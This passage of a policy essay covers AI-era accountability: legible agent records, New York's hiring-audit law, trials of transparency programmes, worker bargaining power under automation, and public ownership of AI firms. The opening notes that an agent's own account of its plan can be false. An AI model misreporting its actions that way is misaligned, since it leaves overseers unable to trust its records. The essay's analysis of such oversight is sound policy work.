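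Researchers, AI companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 drew a distinction close to Tallam's. They use *auditability* for the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, and *legibility* for the ability to understand it. Under their legibility principle, an agent's plan, choice of tools and intermediate steps should make sense to its operators, its users and outsiders it affects. Developers are to build explanations that do more than list actions in a log. The organisation using the agent decides which consequential actions to point out to users as they happen, since nobody can watch every step. An agent's account of its plan can be false, so a readable record also needs entries that the agent did not write, such as the access system's list of the files the agent opened.

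### Simple institutions, or complex ones that AI explains

A government that wants people to understand it could keep its institutions simple, in the spirit of Critch's call for legibility in society's overall structure. Or it could let them become as complex as their work requires and use AI to explain them.

Caputo reads the US Supreme Court's recent decisions as a pursuit of simplicity. In 2024 the Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies about what the law means. In June 2026 it ended a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. These rulings make it easier to see who is responsible for decisions, but do less to help people understand what the experts decided. Caputo agrees with the Court that accountability has eroded, but objects that its remedy weakens expert government just when pandemics, climate change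 and advanced AI call for more of it.

Simplicity is easier to defend for ordinary rules. If a child benefit pays every family the same amount per child, parents can check their payment against one sentence of law. A model that adjusted the benefit to each family's predicted needs might do more for the poorest children at the same cost, but parents would need other software to check that they had received the right sum. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the better targeting is worth and how far parents can trust the checking software.

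Caputo is optimistic about such software. An agency could publish a plain-language explanation with each proposed rule, along with a chatbot that tells people how the rule would affect them and cites the documents behind each answer. Congressional staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how different assumptions would change it. Caputo expects AI to help most with large numbers of similar cases decided under fixed criteria, and less with scientific rules. Caputo sees the most danger in decisions about values, such as how much economic loss to accept for cleaner air, because an agency can use a model to make a political choice look like a technical one.

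Somebody has to check the chatbot's explanations, because the agency that wants the rule would also control the chatbot. Its answers could stress the benefits and mention the costs only briefly without stating anything false. Caputo suggests a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, independent checks on samples of the chatbot's answers, and a right to sue over slanted ones. References to documents help readers catch invented facts, but readers would have to know the documents already to notice an omission.

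If the full record is public, a newspaper or a patients' group can run a different AI over it and publish what the agency's chatbot left out. This fails if the other AI misses the same things, or if nobody has the money and motive to run one. When the two AIs disagree, a person has to decide between them, which is much easier if the disagreement is about a short rule than if it is about the internal workings of a model.

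So simplicity is probably best applied selectively. The science behind an air-quality limit can fill thousands of pages as long as the limit is one number, a named official is responsible for it, and anyone can find out how to challenge it. AI can then help people explore the science, and people who distrust the AI still know what the rule is and where to complain.

### What happened when New York required disclosure

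All of these proposals assume that organisations will disclose what the law requires. New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of that assumption. It covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such software unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

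A few months later, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports in all.

The 95% of employers that posted nothing were not necessarily all breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they do this. Two firms using the same program can therefore have different duties. A firm that has posted nothing might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, or might have seen the results of an audit and decided not to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".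 The law's design thus prevents anyone from measuring how often employers break it.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A firm fined the maximum of $1,500 a day would pay about $547,500 a year, while evidence of bias could expose it to a much more expensive discrimination case. In nearly all the published audits, the ratios between groups' selection rates were above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a lower ratio suggests discrimination. The software may have been fair, or firms with bad results may not have published them.

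Enforcement did little to change these incentives. The state Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined it in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department has agreed to most of the recommended improvements. The city has also been slow to improve control of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has only partly carried out recommendations the Comptroller made in 2023.

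These results give courts reason to be cautious about deferring to audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A court that deferred to audits of this kind, or to the department's review of them, would have approved many that deserved closer scrutiny. Caputo's proposal does call for set standards and independent verification. It would be safer still if a separate body repeated a random sample of audits and published how often its findings differed.

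### Whether information changes what the powerful do

Even full compliance would not have helped many applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The comprehension account depends on people using the information they receive to make somebody behave differently. Researchers have tested whether people do this in elections and health clinics.

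*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of Metaketa I, a project that coordinated the design of seven randomised trials for six countries. Research teams gave some voters nonpartisan information about how their politicians had performed, and compared their behaviour with that of voters who did not get it. The teams agreed on how to combine the results before seeing any data, so they could not choose a favourable method afterwards. Overall, they found no evidence that typical campaigns of this kind changed how people voted. The trials tested campaigns before an election, so they provide less evidence about what years of steady reporting might do.

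Clinics seemed more promising at first. In a 2009 study of 50 rural health centres in Uganda, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested report cards on the quality of each clinic. The lecture slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* describe how villagers and clinic staff received the cards, met to discuss them and drew up joint plans for improvement. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports that deaths among children under five were 33% lower where this happened. Infants also weighed more, immunisation rose, and staff absences and waiting times fell.

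A much larger trial did not reproduce them. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, modelled their programme closely on the first one and tested it across 376 health centres in 16 districts, surveying more than 14,000 households in three waves. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly. But *Can Citizen Pressure be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, which presents the same trial, reports no effect on clinic use, or on child mortality and other health outcomes. Nor did citizens do more to monitor health workers or hold them to account.

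The larger trial deserves more weight in estimating the average effect, since a few unusual villages can easily sway a study of 50 clinics. Its most useful finding for the comprehension account is that informed villagers did not put pressure on staff, although the theory predicted they would. Staff still improved a little, perhaps because they were responding to the attention itself. Innovations for Poverty Action concludes that information combined with more oversight can marginally change how frontline workers behave.

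The political scientist Jonathan Fox offered an explanation in *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015), before the results of the larger trial or of Metaketa I were out. Fox reviewed earlier evaluations and separated two kinds of programme. Some give local people information and hope that they will act on it. Others also help people organise, and link them to officials who can investigate and punish. The evidence was mixed for the first kind and more encouraging for the second. In Fox's terms, citizens' voice needs "teeth". A Ugandan villager who learns that the nurse is often absent, for example, cannot dock the nurse's pay. The later trials fit this reading, although programmes of the second kind combine so many measures that it is hard to tell which ones work.

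Defenders of transparency have two good replies. The first is that a programme's results depend on the conditions it starts from. Raffler and colleagues themselves stress baseline health conditions, and report cards can prevent more deaths where clinics are neglecting basic care. The second, stronger reply is that the trials looked for effects among the wrong people. Most disclosure works through a small number of readers who already have some power, such as journalists, auditors and opposition politicians. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2008 that after Brazil's federal government audited randomly selected municipalities and published the findings, corrupt mayors did worse at the next election, especially where local radio could spread the news. New York's Comptroller could find those 17 potential problems only because the law required employers to post their audits.

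This reply justifies disclosure, but not the idea that information is enough. In a later study of the Brazilian audits (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. A government that passes a disclosure law should therefore be able to say who will read the disclosures and what those readers can do about them.

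### Testing records and disclosure laws

Readable records meet the comprehension account's own standard better than disclosure laws do, because a government can measure whether the records work. It could give outsiders a batch of year-old case files, ask them to recover Tallam's seven facts and see how often their answers agree. New York, by contrast, can count the audits on employers' websites, but that count doesn't show whether applicants understand the software better.

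If the leverage account is right, a dossier would keep some of its value as long as agencies obey the courts, since it gives people evidence to challenge a decision. Local Law 144 offers much less, because it requires employers to report bias but does not forbid them to use a biased system, and it gives applicants no right to sue. Adding a limit on bias and a right to enforce it would make the same audits useful on either account.

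AI could also weaken these policies. Official text now takes almost no effort to produce, so a 200-page preamble could become a 2,000-page one, and Caputo notes that synthetic comments are already flooding consultations. An agency that rents its model, chatbot and auditing tools from one supplier will struggle to demand access to inspect them, so Caputo wants audit rights in the contract and publicly built systems for core functions. Tallam's problem may be harder to notice. As AI takes over casework, the staff who know how to read the old files will leave, but the files will look as complete as ever. An agency could detect this loss of knowledge early by having its remaining staff reconstruct a few past decisions each year without AI.

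## Keeping human work necessary

People who understand an employer or a ministry still have little influence over it if they have nothing to withhold. For most adults, the easiest thing to withhold is their work. A government can protect this bargaining power by encouraging technology that makes people more useful alongside AI, so that employers keep needing them. It can also require employers by law to use people they do not need.

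### What being needed is worth

Suppose a firm makes 100 a year with its workers and could make 60 without them, while the workers would earn nothing if pay talks broke down. A deal then gains the two sides 40 in total. If they split that gain equally, the workers get 20 and the firm gets 80. In general, the workers get half the difference between what the firm makes with them and what it could make without them.

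Now suppose AI improves until the firm could make 95 alone. A deal adds only 5, so the workers get 2.5. They still have their jobs and the firm still makes 100, but they have lost seven-eighths of their pay because a strike would now cost the firm very little.

If a law forbids the firm to run without the workers, the firm makes nothing when talks fail, and each side gets 50. Without the law the firm would get 97.5, so repeal is worth 47.5 a year to it.

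| Situation | Made together | Firm alone | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| AI that can almost replace the workers | 100 | 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| The same AI, with a law requiring workers | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A tool that is useful only with workers | 140 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A tool that also helps the firm do without them | 140 | 130 | 5 | 135 |

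Both tools at the bottom of the table raise output by 40%, but one doubles the workers' pay and the other cuts it by three-quarters. A government that wants to preserve leverage therefore has to consider how much worse the firm would do without its workers, not just how much a tool raises productivity.

The example leaves out other employers. A worker who can take a job elsewhere loses less if talks fail, so they can hold out for more. This option helps when one firm automates, but much less when AI can do the same work everywhere.

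### Technology that makes people more useful

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most prominent economic case for this approach in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer have a reason to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, though it also helps novices compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few workers.

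Only the spacecraft tool, which gives people new tasks, is unambiguously pro-worker on this definition. Such tasks have mattered a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But a new task raises pay only if few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, yet the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because controllers take years to train. Their scarcity also makes a strike by controllers harder to break.

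Employers may not want tools that make their workers harder to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that some managers automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, even when this lowers total output. The firm in the example, which gets 80 before AI, might buy a machine that reduces joint output to 96 but lets the firm make 90 without the workers. The firm's share would then rise to 93 and the workers' would fall to 3. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, so workers with the most bargaining power may face the strongest effort to replace them.

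To change these incentives, they suggest nine policies, such as research grants, stricter antitrust enforcement and equal tax treatment for hiring people and buying software. Bell and Korinek (2024) had already proposed a similar tax reform in *AI's economic peril to democracy*. The most practical suggestion may be to start with health care and education, because the government pays many of the bills there. Public insurance covers 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. A government could therefore ask for tools that let nurses treat more conditions, without first persuading private employers to want them.

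It would still have to decide which tools qualify. The economist Joshua Gans complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper never makes this clear. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. If automation makes a product much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs extra workers. A tool that merely helps people work faster can eliminate some of their jobs if demand hardly rises.

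Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, since they class tools that only speed people up as ambiguous for workers. They contrast Amazon's app for hiring, monitoring and dismissing delivery drivers with an AI assistant that helps cleaners with disabilities do their jobs. They guess that the two use similar technology and differ mainly in what the employer wants to do with them. An official who inspected only the software could therefore not tell which one to subsidise. A subsidy would work better if it depended on what happened to pay and responsibilities after the tool was introduced.

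In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine want technology of this kind because no legislature can repeal the incentive it gives powerful actors to treat people well. This part of their programme, which they call "diffuse", includes faster ways for people to direct AI systems, models that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge, and tools that help people control their data. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so their programme relies partly on law to keep people necessary.

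They admit that such tools may mostly reward exceptional people, but argue that states would still invest in the whole population to find them. That gives a government a reason to fund schools, but hardly any reason to look after a fifty-year-old it already knows is not exceptional.

### Laws and contracts that require a human

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have one of the strongest protections against automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed the ports for three days in October 2024. Its current contract, which members ratified in February 2025, runs until 30 September 2030. The contract bars fully automated terminals and equipment, and employers must agree on staffing with the union before they introduce partly automated machines. The dockworkers won these terms because ships could not unload without them, and the terms might still give them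 bargaining power if ports come to need them less.

Screenwriters bargained more over credit and pay than over how many writers studios had to hire. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that Hollywood writers welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI because it threatened to make their expertise less valuable. After a long strike, the Writers Guild of America won an agreement in 2023 under which AI output does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or fee. Studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The agreement also set a minimum number of writers for many television series. But it did not ban studios from using AI, and it lasted only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over these terms again.

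Rules that require human workers can change when the government does. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two for most trains in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a new version in 2024. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Governments can also stop workers from using their leverage. In December 2022, Congress imposed a contract on rail unions to prevent a national strike because the economy depended so heavily on the trains.

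Professional licences are an older and much more common way of keeping workers necessary by law. A law that reserves a treatment for doctors keeps doctors necessary even if a nurse with good software could provide it. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen such rules. They point to research finding that licensing raises prices and has mixed effects on quality at best, and they expect established professions to use it to shut out newly capable rivals. Their advice conflicts with protecting every job by law. But licences restrict which people may do a task, while crew-size rules require that people be involved at all, so a government could let nurses do more of what doctors do and still forbid hospitals to treat patients with no human in charge.

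### Why employers would try to escape

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. In the bargaining example, the firm has that incentive even before the law reduces total output. With AI that could make 95 alone, total output is 100 with or without the law. But the law moves 47.5 from the firm to the workers, and the firm would spend money to get it back.

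The firm's incentive to seek repeal also grows as AI improves, even if the law stays the same. As long as the firm does better with workers than without them, repeal is worth half of what the firm could make alone. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs 10 and has a one in four chance of ending the law for a year. If the firm could make 60 alone, repeal is worth 30, so the campaign brings in 7.5 on average, which is less than it costs. If the firm could make 95 alone, the campaign brings in almost 12 on average, so it is worth paying for.

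If AI gets good enough for the firm to make 120 without workers, the law also wastes output. The firm then gives up 70, of which 50 goes to the workers and 20 is lost. It might move abroad, or pay someone to sit beside a machine and do nothing. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries accept such losses, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least power. Such limits therefore depend on international coordination.

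Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has since stated more sharply their view that these limits are stopgaps. Douglas expects red tape against gradual disempowerment to fail in the long run but thinks it is crucial in the short run, if people can find barriers that are both useful and feasible. The example supports this view, because the law raises the workers' pay from 2.5 to 50 for as long as it lasts, and they can spend some of the money defending the law or buying something more durable.

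Workers may even be able to sell the protection itself. When the firm could make 120 alone, it could pay the workers 60 a year to stay at home and keep 60, so both sides would get more than the 50 they each get under the law. Dockworkers on the US West Coast made a similar bargain in 1960, when their union accepted labour-saving machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. A union can make such a trade if its protection is in a contract, but if the protection is in a statute, the legislature decides and may repeal the law without paying the workers anything.

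### Would a longer period of usefulness help?

Nobody in this debate expects tools for working with AI to keep people economically necessary forever. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) doubts that working on them is a good use of effort even in the meantime. He points out that companies already have huge incentives to make people using AI more productive, so extra effort adds little. The benefit would be a somewhat longer period in which people still matter alongside powerful AI. Speeding up the economy in general might not even extend that period, because it would also speed up AI development.

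Both sides use the coding tool Cursor as an example. Drago and Laine praised it in 2025 as a fast-growing product that leaves the human in charge. Greenblatt does not count it as progress against this danger. A tool that keeps programmers useful for longer can also help AI developers write the code for systems that replace programmers.

Evidence from 2026 strengthens this objection. METR, which tests AI models, studied one leading company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence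 that METR found most informative.

The finding counts against coding tools more than against a diagnostic aid for nurses, because the aid will not be used to design the next model. But the aid probably runs on a general model, and what a hospital pays for it helps fund that model's successor.

In a comment replying to Greenblatt's post, Laine conceded that making people more productive matters less if AI advances very fast. But Laine thinks extra time lets people notice what is happening, work out which policies they want and organise to get them. It also lets them enter the most dangerous period with more power. The value of time for organising falls quickly as AI speeds up, because elections and movements do not speed up with it. But people may gain more power each year, since AI makes them more productive. Drago and Laine hope that many people will use this time to gain a share in the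 AI economy, so that they still own something valuable when their labour no longer is.

Laine also disputes that the race to replace people is inevitable, and estimates that the share of it due to culture and past choices is closer to 50% than to 5%. Another commenter replied that automation accounts for more than 99% of AI's value, because a system that still needs a person for the rare difficult cases saves an employer very little. If so, a company that builds only assistants gives up nearly all the money it could make, and culture would have to be very strong to keep it doing so.

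The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much time there is. In 2025 Drago and Laine used METR's time horizons, which measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. They calculated that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, and almost nine before it could complete year-long ones. They expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few years.

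Progress has been much faster than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued, models would complete tasks as long as a working month (167 hours) with 50% reliability around September 2027. For models in 2025, the horizon at 80% reliability was roughly a fifth of the horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability around the spring of 2028, almost four years earlier than Drago and Laine calculated.

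Measurement errors would do little to change this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by just over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although it could change more if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the relationship between task length and difficulty is steadier for longer tasks, which matter for a forecast.

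A greater uncertainty is whether the trend applies to work whose results are hard to check. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context, and that prediction has been more accurate than the dates they forecast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer with clear specifications may therefore lose leverage years before a head teacher does.

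### What the job figures can show

Acemoglu expects much slower change. In a July 2026 essay that the Chinese outlet Huxiu republished, he estimates that AI will be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. Organisations take a long time to adapt to new technology, and most jobs need more reliability than AI yet offers. A model can pass a test long before an employer reorganises a department around it, so his estimate contradicts METR's results less directly than it seems to.

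Studies disagree about AI's effect on young workers, who might feel it first. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount has not discernibly fallen. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

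So AI may be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, but it has not yet made workers in general unnecessary. But even good employment figures would be weak evidence that people still have leverage. In the bargaining example, the workers kept their jobs, but their pay fell from 20 to 2.5 because the firm could have replaced them. A government worried about leverage should also watch whether pay falls in exposed occupations that are still hiring, and whether strikes there cost employers less than they used to.

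### How long the protection would last

A law that requires employers to use human workers immediately increases what they would lose in a strike. Technology has this effect only if the firm cannot use it equally well to replace people. Either way, particular workers have the leverage, not the public. If the AI-run water utility in the imaginary town of Alder still needed forty technicians, they could threaten to stop the pumps in a dispute over their pay. Other residents who were concerned about water quality would have to persuade the technicians to make that threat on their behalf.

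If the comprehension account is right, human workers are instead valuable because they know how the institution works from the inside. Caseworkers who still decide difficult claims can notice when the software makes a strange decision. Someone who only clicks "approve" because the law requires a human learns very little and may forget how to do the job. On that account, a crew-size rule is worth having only if the crew still makes real decisions.

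Better AI weakens both kinds of policy, and expecting it can weaken them even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues describe how firms and workers stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more necessary. A twenty-year-old who expects AI to direct aircraft will not spend years learning to do it, even if a law promises that airports will always employ controllers.

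Workers therefore have good reason to bargain early. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* urges British ministers to give unions new bargaining rights now and to make employers consult staff before introducing AI. Workers who wait until their work is no longer necessary will have little to offer in return for such rights. In September 2030, the US dockworkers will have to renegotiate their ban on full automation with employers who will have had almost six more years to prepare to run the ports without them.

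## Giving people ownership stakes in AI

If employers stop needing people's work, people could still own part of whatever replaces them. Drago and Laine hope that workers will use their remaining bargaining power to get such a share. AI companies and politicians have proposed several ways to spread ownership, which differ in who holds the asset, who votes and who can cancel the payments. Owners of voting shares can help dismiss a company's directors, while people who get a yearly cheque from a government fund depend on whoever sets the amount.

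### Funds that own shares for everyone

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, whose terms Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would let every citizen, including people with no investments, share in the growth that AI brings. Governments and AI companies would decide together where its initial funding should come from. It could hold "diversified, long-term assets", including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

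These terms do not specify how large the fund would be, where its money would come from or who would vote its shares. Since the returns only "could" go to citizens, nobody would have a right to them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the gaps may be deliberate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested a more definite source of money. Companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If a company issued new shares to do this and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of the company after ten years and more than half after 28. By then, a fund meant to share income could be used to control the AI industry, and somebody would have to decide how to vote its shares.

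OpenAI has also discussed a much smaller gift with the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1% to 5% of the company's equity, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) uses a company worth $3 trillion as an example. A 5% stake in it would be worth $150 billion. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value annually, each of the roughly 340 million Americans would get about $22.

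Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. A bill he introduced in June 2026 would take half the stock of the largest US AI companies as a one-time tax, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* says the tax would apply to companies with over $200 million in gross receipts from AI, which would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, so a 5% dividend would pay each American just over $1,000 a year. Paying everyone $12,000 at the same rate would require a fund almost twelve times as large. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but people's payments would still fall with the share price because the dividend is a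 percentage of the fund.

Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the bill specifies who would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list that Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and they would use the votes to block company decisions that harm the public. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies might challenge it as unconstitutional.

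Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Axios similarly argues that smaller stakes would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. The commissioners would face this conflict whenever they considered stopping a profitable but dangerous project, because stopping it could reduce every voter's dividend.

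### Personal accounts and taxes on AI use

A government can also put shares in people's own names. On 4 July 2026, the United States launched savings accounts for children, called Trump Accounts. Semafor's *White House marks Trump Accounts launch* reports that more than 6 million children had already signed up, and that 1.4 million of them were eligible for $1,000 from the government. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains that, by law, the accounts may hold only funds that track the overall US stock market, such as S&P 500 index funds. A handful of technology companies with large AI businesses make up over 40% of that index, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a child with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund has more than $400 in those companies.

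If AI companies give the government shares, the accounts could receive them. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured this, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's version would be harder to reverse, because a later Congress could cut a fund's dividend in an ordinary budget but would have to take property from millions of children to empty the accounts. However, the accounts would give those children hardly any control, because index fund managers normally vote the shares.

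Taxes on AI use would not change who owns the shares. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and AI companies bill for. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company running the model would check the number of tokens. If it could not, the government would assume a typical number for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet made the first two methods work, so for now the tax would need the third, the most intrusive.

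They present the tax mainly as a way to protect government revenue, so a legislature would have to decide separately to pay the money out. Other proposals include that step. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) mentions one from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, who wants a 10% surcharge held in a protected fund for displaced workers. Because the surcharge is a percentage, it avoids an objection that Wossnig reports from a critic, which is that the price of a token has fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon exceed the price.

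| Design | Who holds the asset | Who votes | Who can reduce or cancel the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sanders's fund | The US Treasury | Seven commissioners | Congress |
| Trump Accounts | The child | Index fund managers | No regular payment to cancel |
| Token tax | The AI companies' existing owners | The existing owners | The legislature |
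| Shares bought directly | The shareholder | Depends on the class of share | The company's board |

### Why owning shares may bring no control

A share usually combines a claim on a company's profits with a vote, but a company can sell one without the other. Anthropic almost did that when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

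Shareholders other than the founders gained almost no control of Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes how the company divides power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without the founders losing that vote. They lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

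The new shareholders could not have run Anthropic even under ordinary rules, because they had bought only about 5% of it, based on its value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. The special share would matter more if the public later bought a larger stake. A wealth fund that bought half of Anthropic's stock would get half the dividends but could still lose any vote that the founders opposed. A law like Sanders's would therefore have to change the company's rules as well as take its shares. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill does provide for board seats and other governance rights.

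There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's arrangement. Shareholders may press a company to release a product before it is safe, and trustees who own no stock have less reason to give in. One vote per share would not give ordinary people control either, since the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of equities, as Gardels reports. People would have equal control only if each had the same number of votes, regardless of wealth.

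### What changes when the state pays everyone

Most governments now depend on their citizens' work for money. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK. If AI companies replaced the workers and the government taxed the companies to support them, citizens would start to need the state's payments at the same time as the state stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. People would have solved an economic problem by relying on a state that had less reason to serve them and had gained economic leverage over them.

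A million households that each pay $20,000 a year in tax and receive $5,000 in benefits could deprive the government of $20 billion a year by refusing to pay. If automation left each household paying no tax and receiving $30,000 a year, they would have no tax to withhold, and the government could threaten to stop payments to any household with a member who joined a protest.

Token taxes have this problem too, but Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt them early, before states lose their incentive to look after citizens. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because voters have bargaining power now and could insist on terms that later governments would find hard to change.

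*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a harsher case, in which the owners of technology decide how much basic income everyone else gets. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Suppose each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make, and people can earn 10 without support, so they buy the first ten goods. The maker of the eighth good wants no basic income, because everyone can already afford that good. The maker of the twelfth wants a one-third tax on profits, which pays for a basic income of 2, just enough for people to buy the first twelve goods. If the owners set the tax by lobbying, the makers of necessities win and there is no basic income.

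Saint-Paul's model assumes that the owners hold political power, so it cannot show that they will gain that power. But it shows that even owners who favour a basic income might want it only because they need customers, and would set its level to meet that need.

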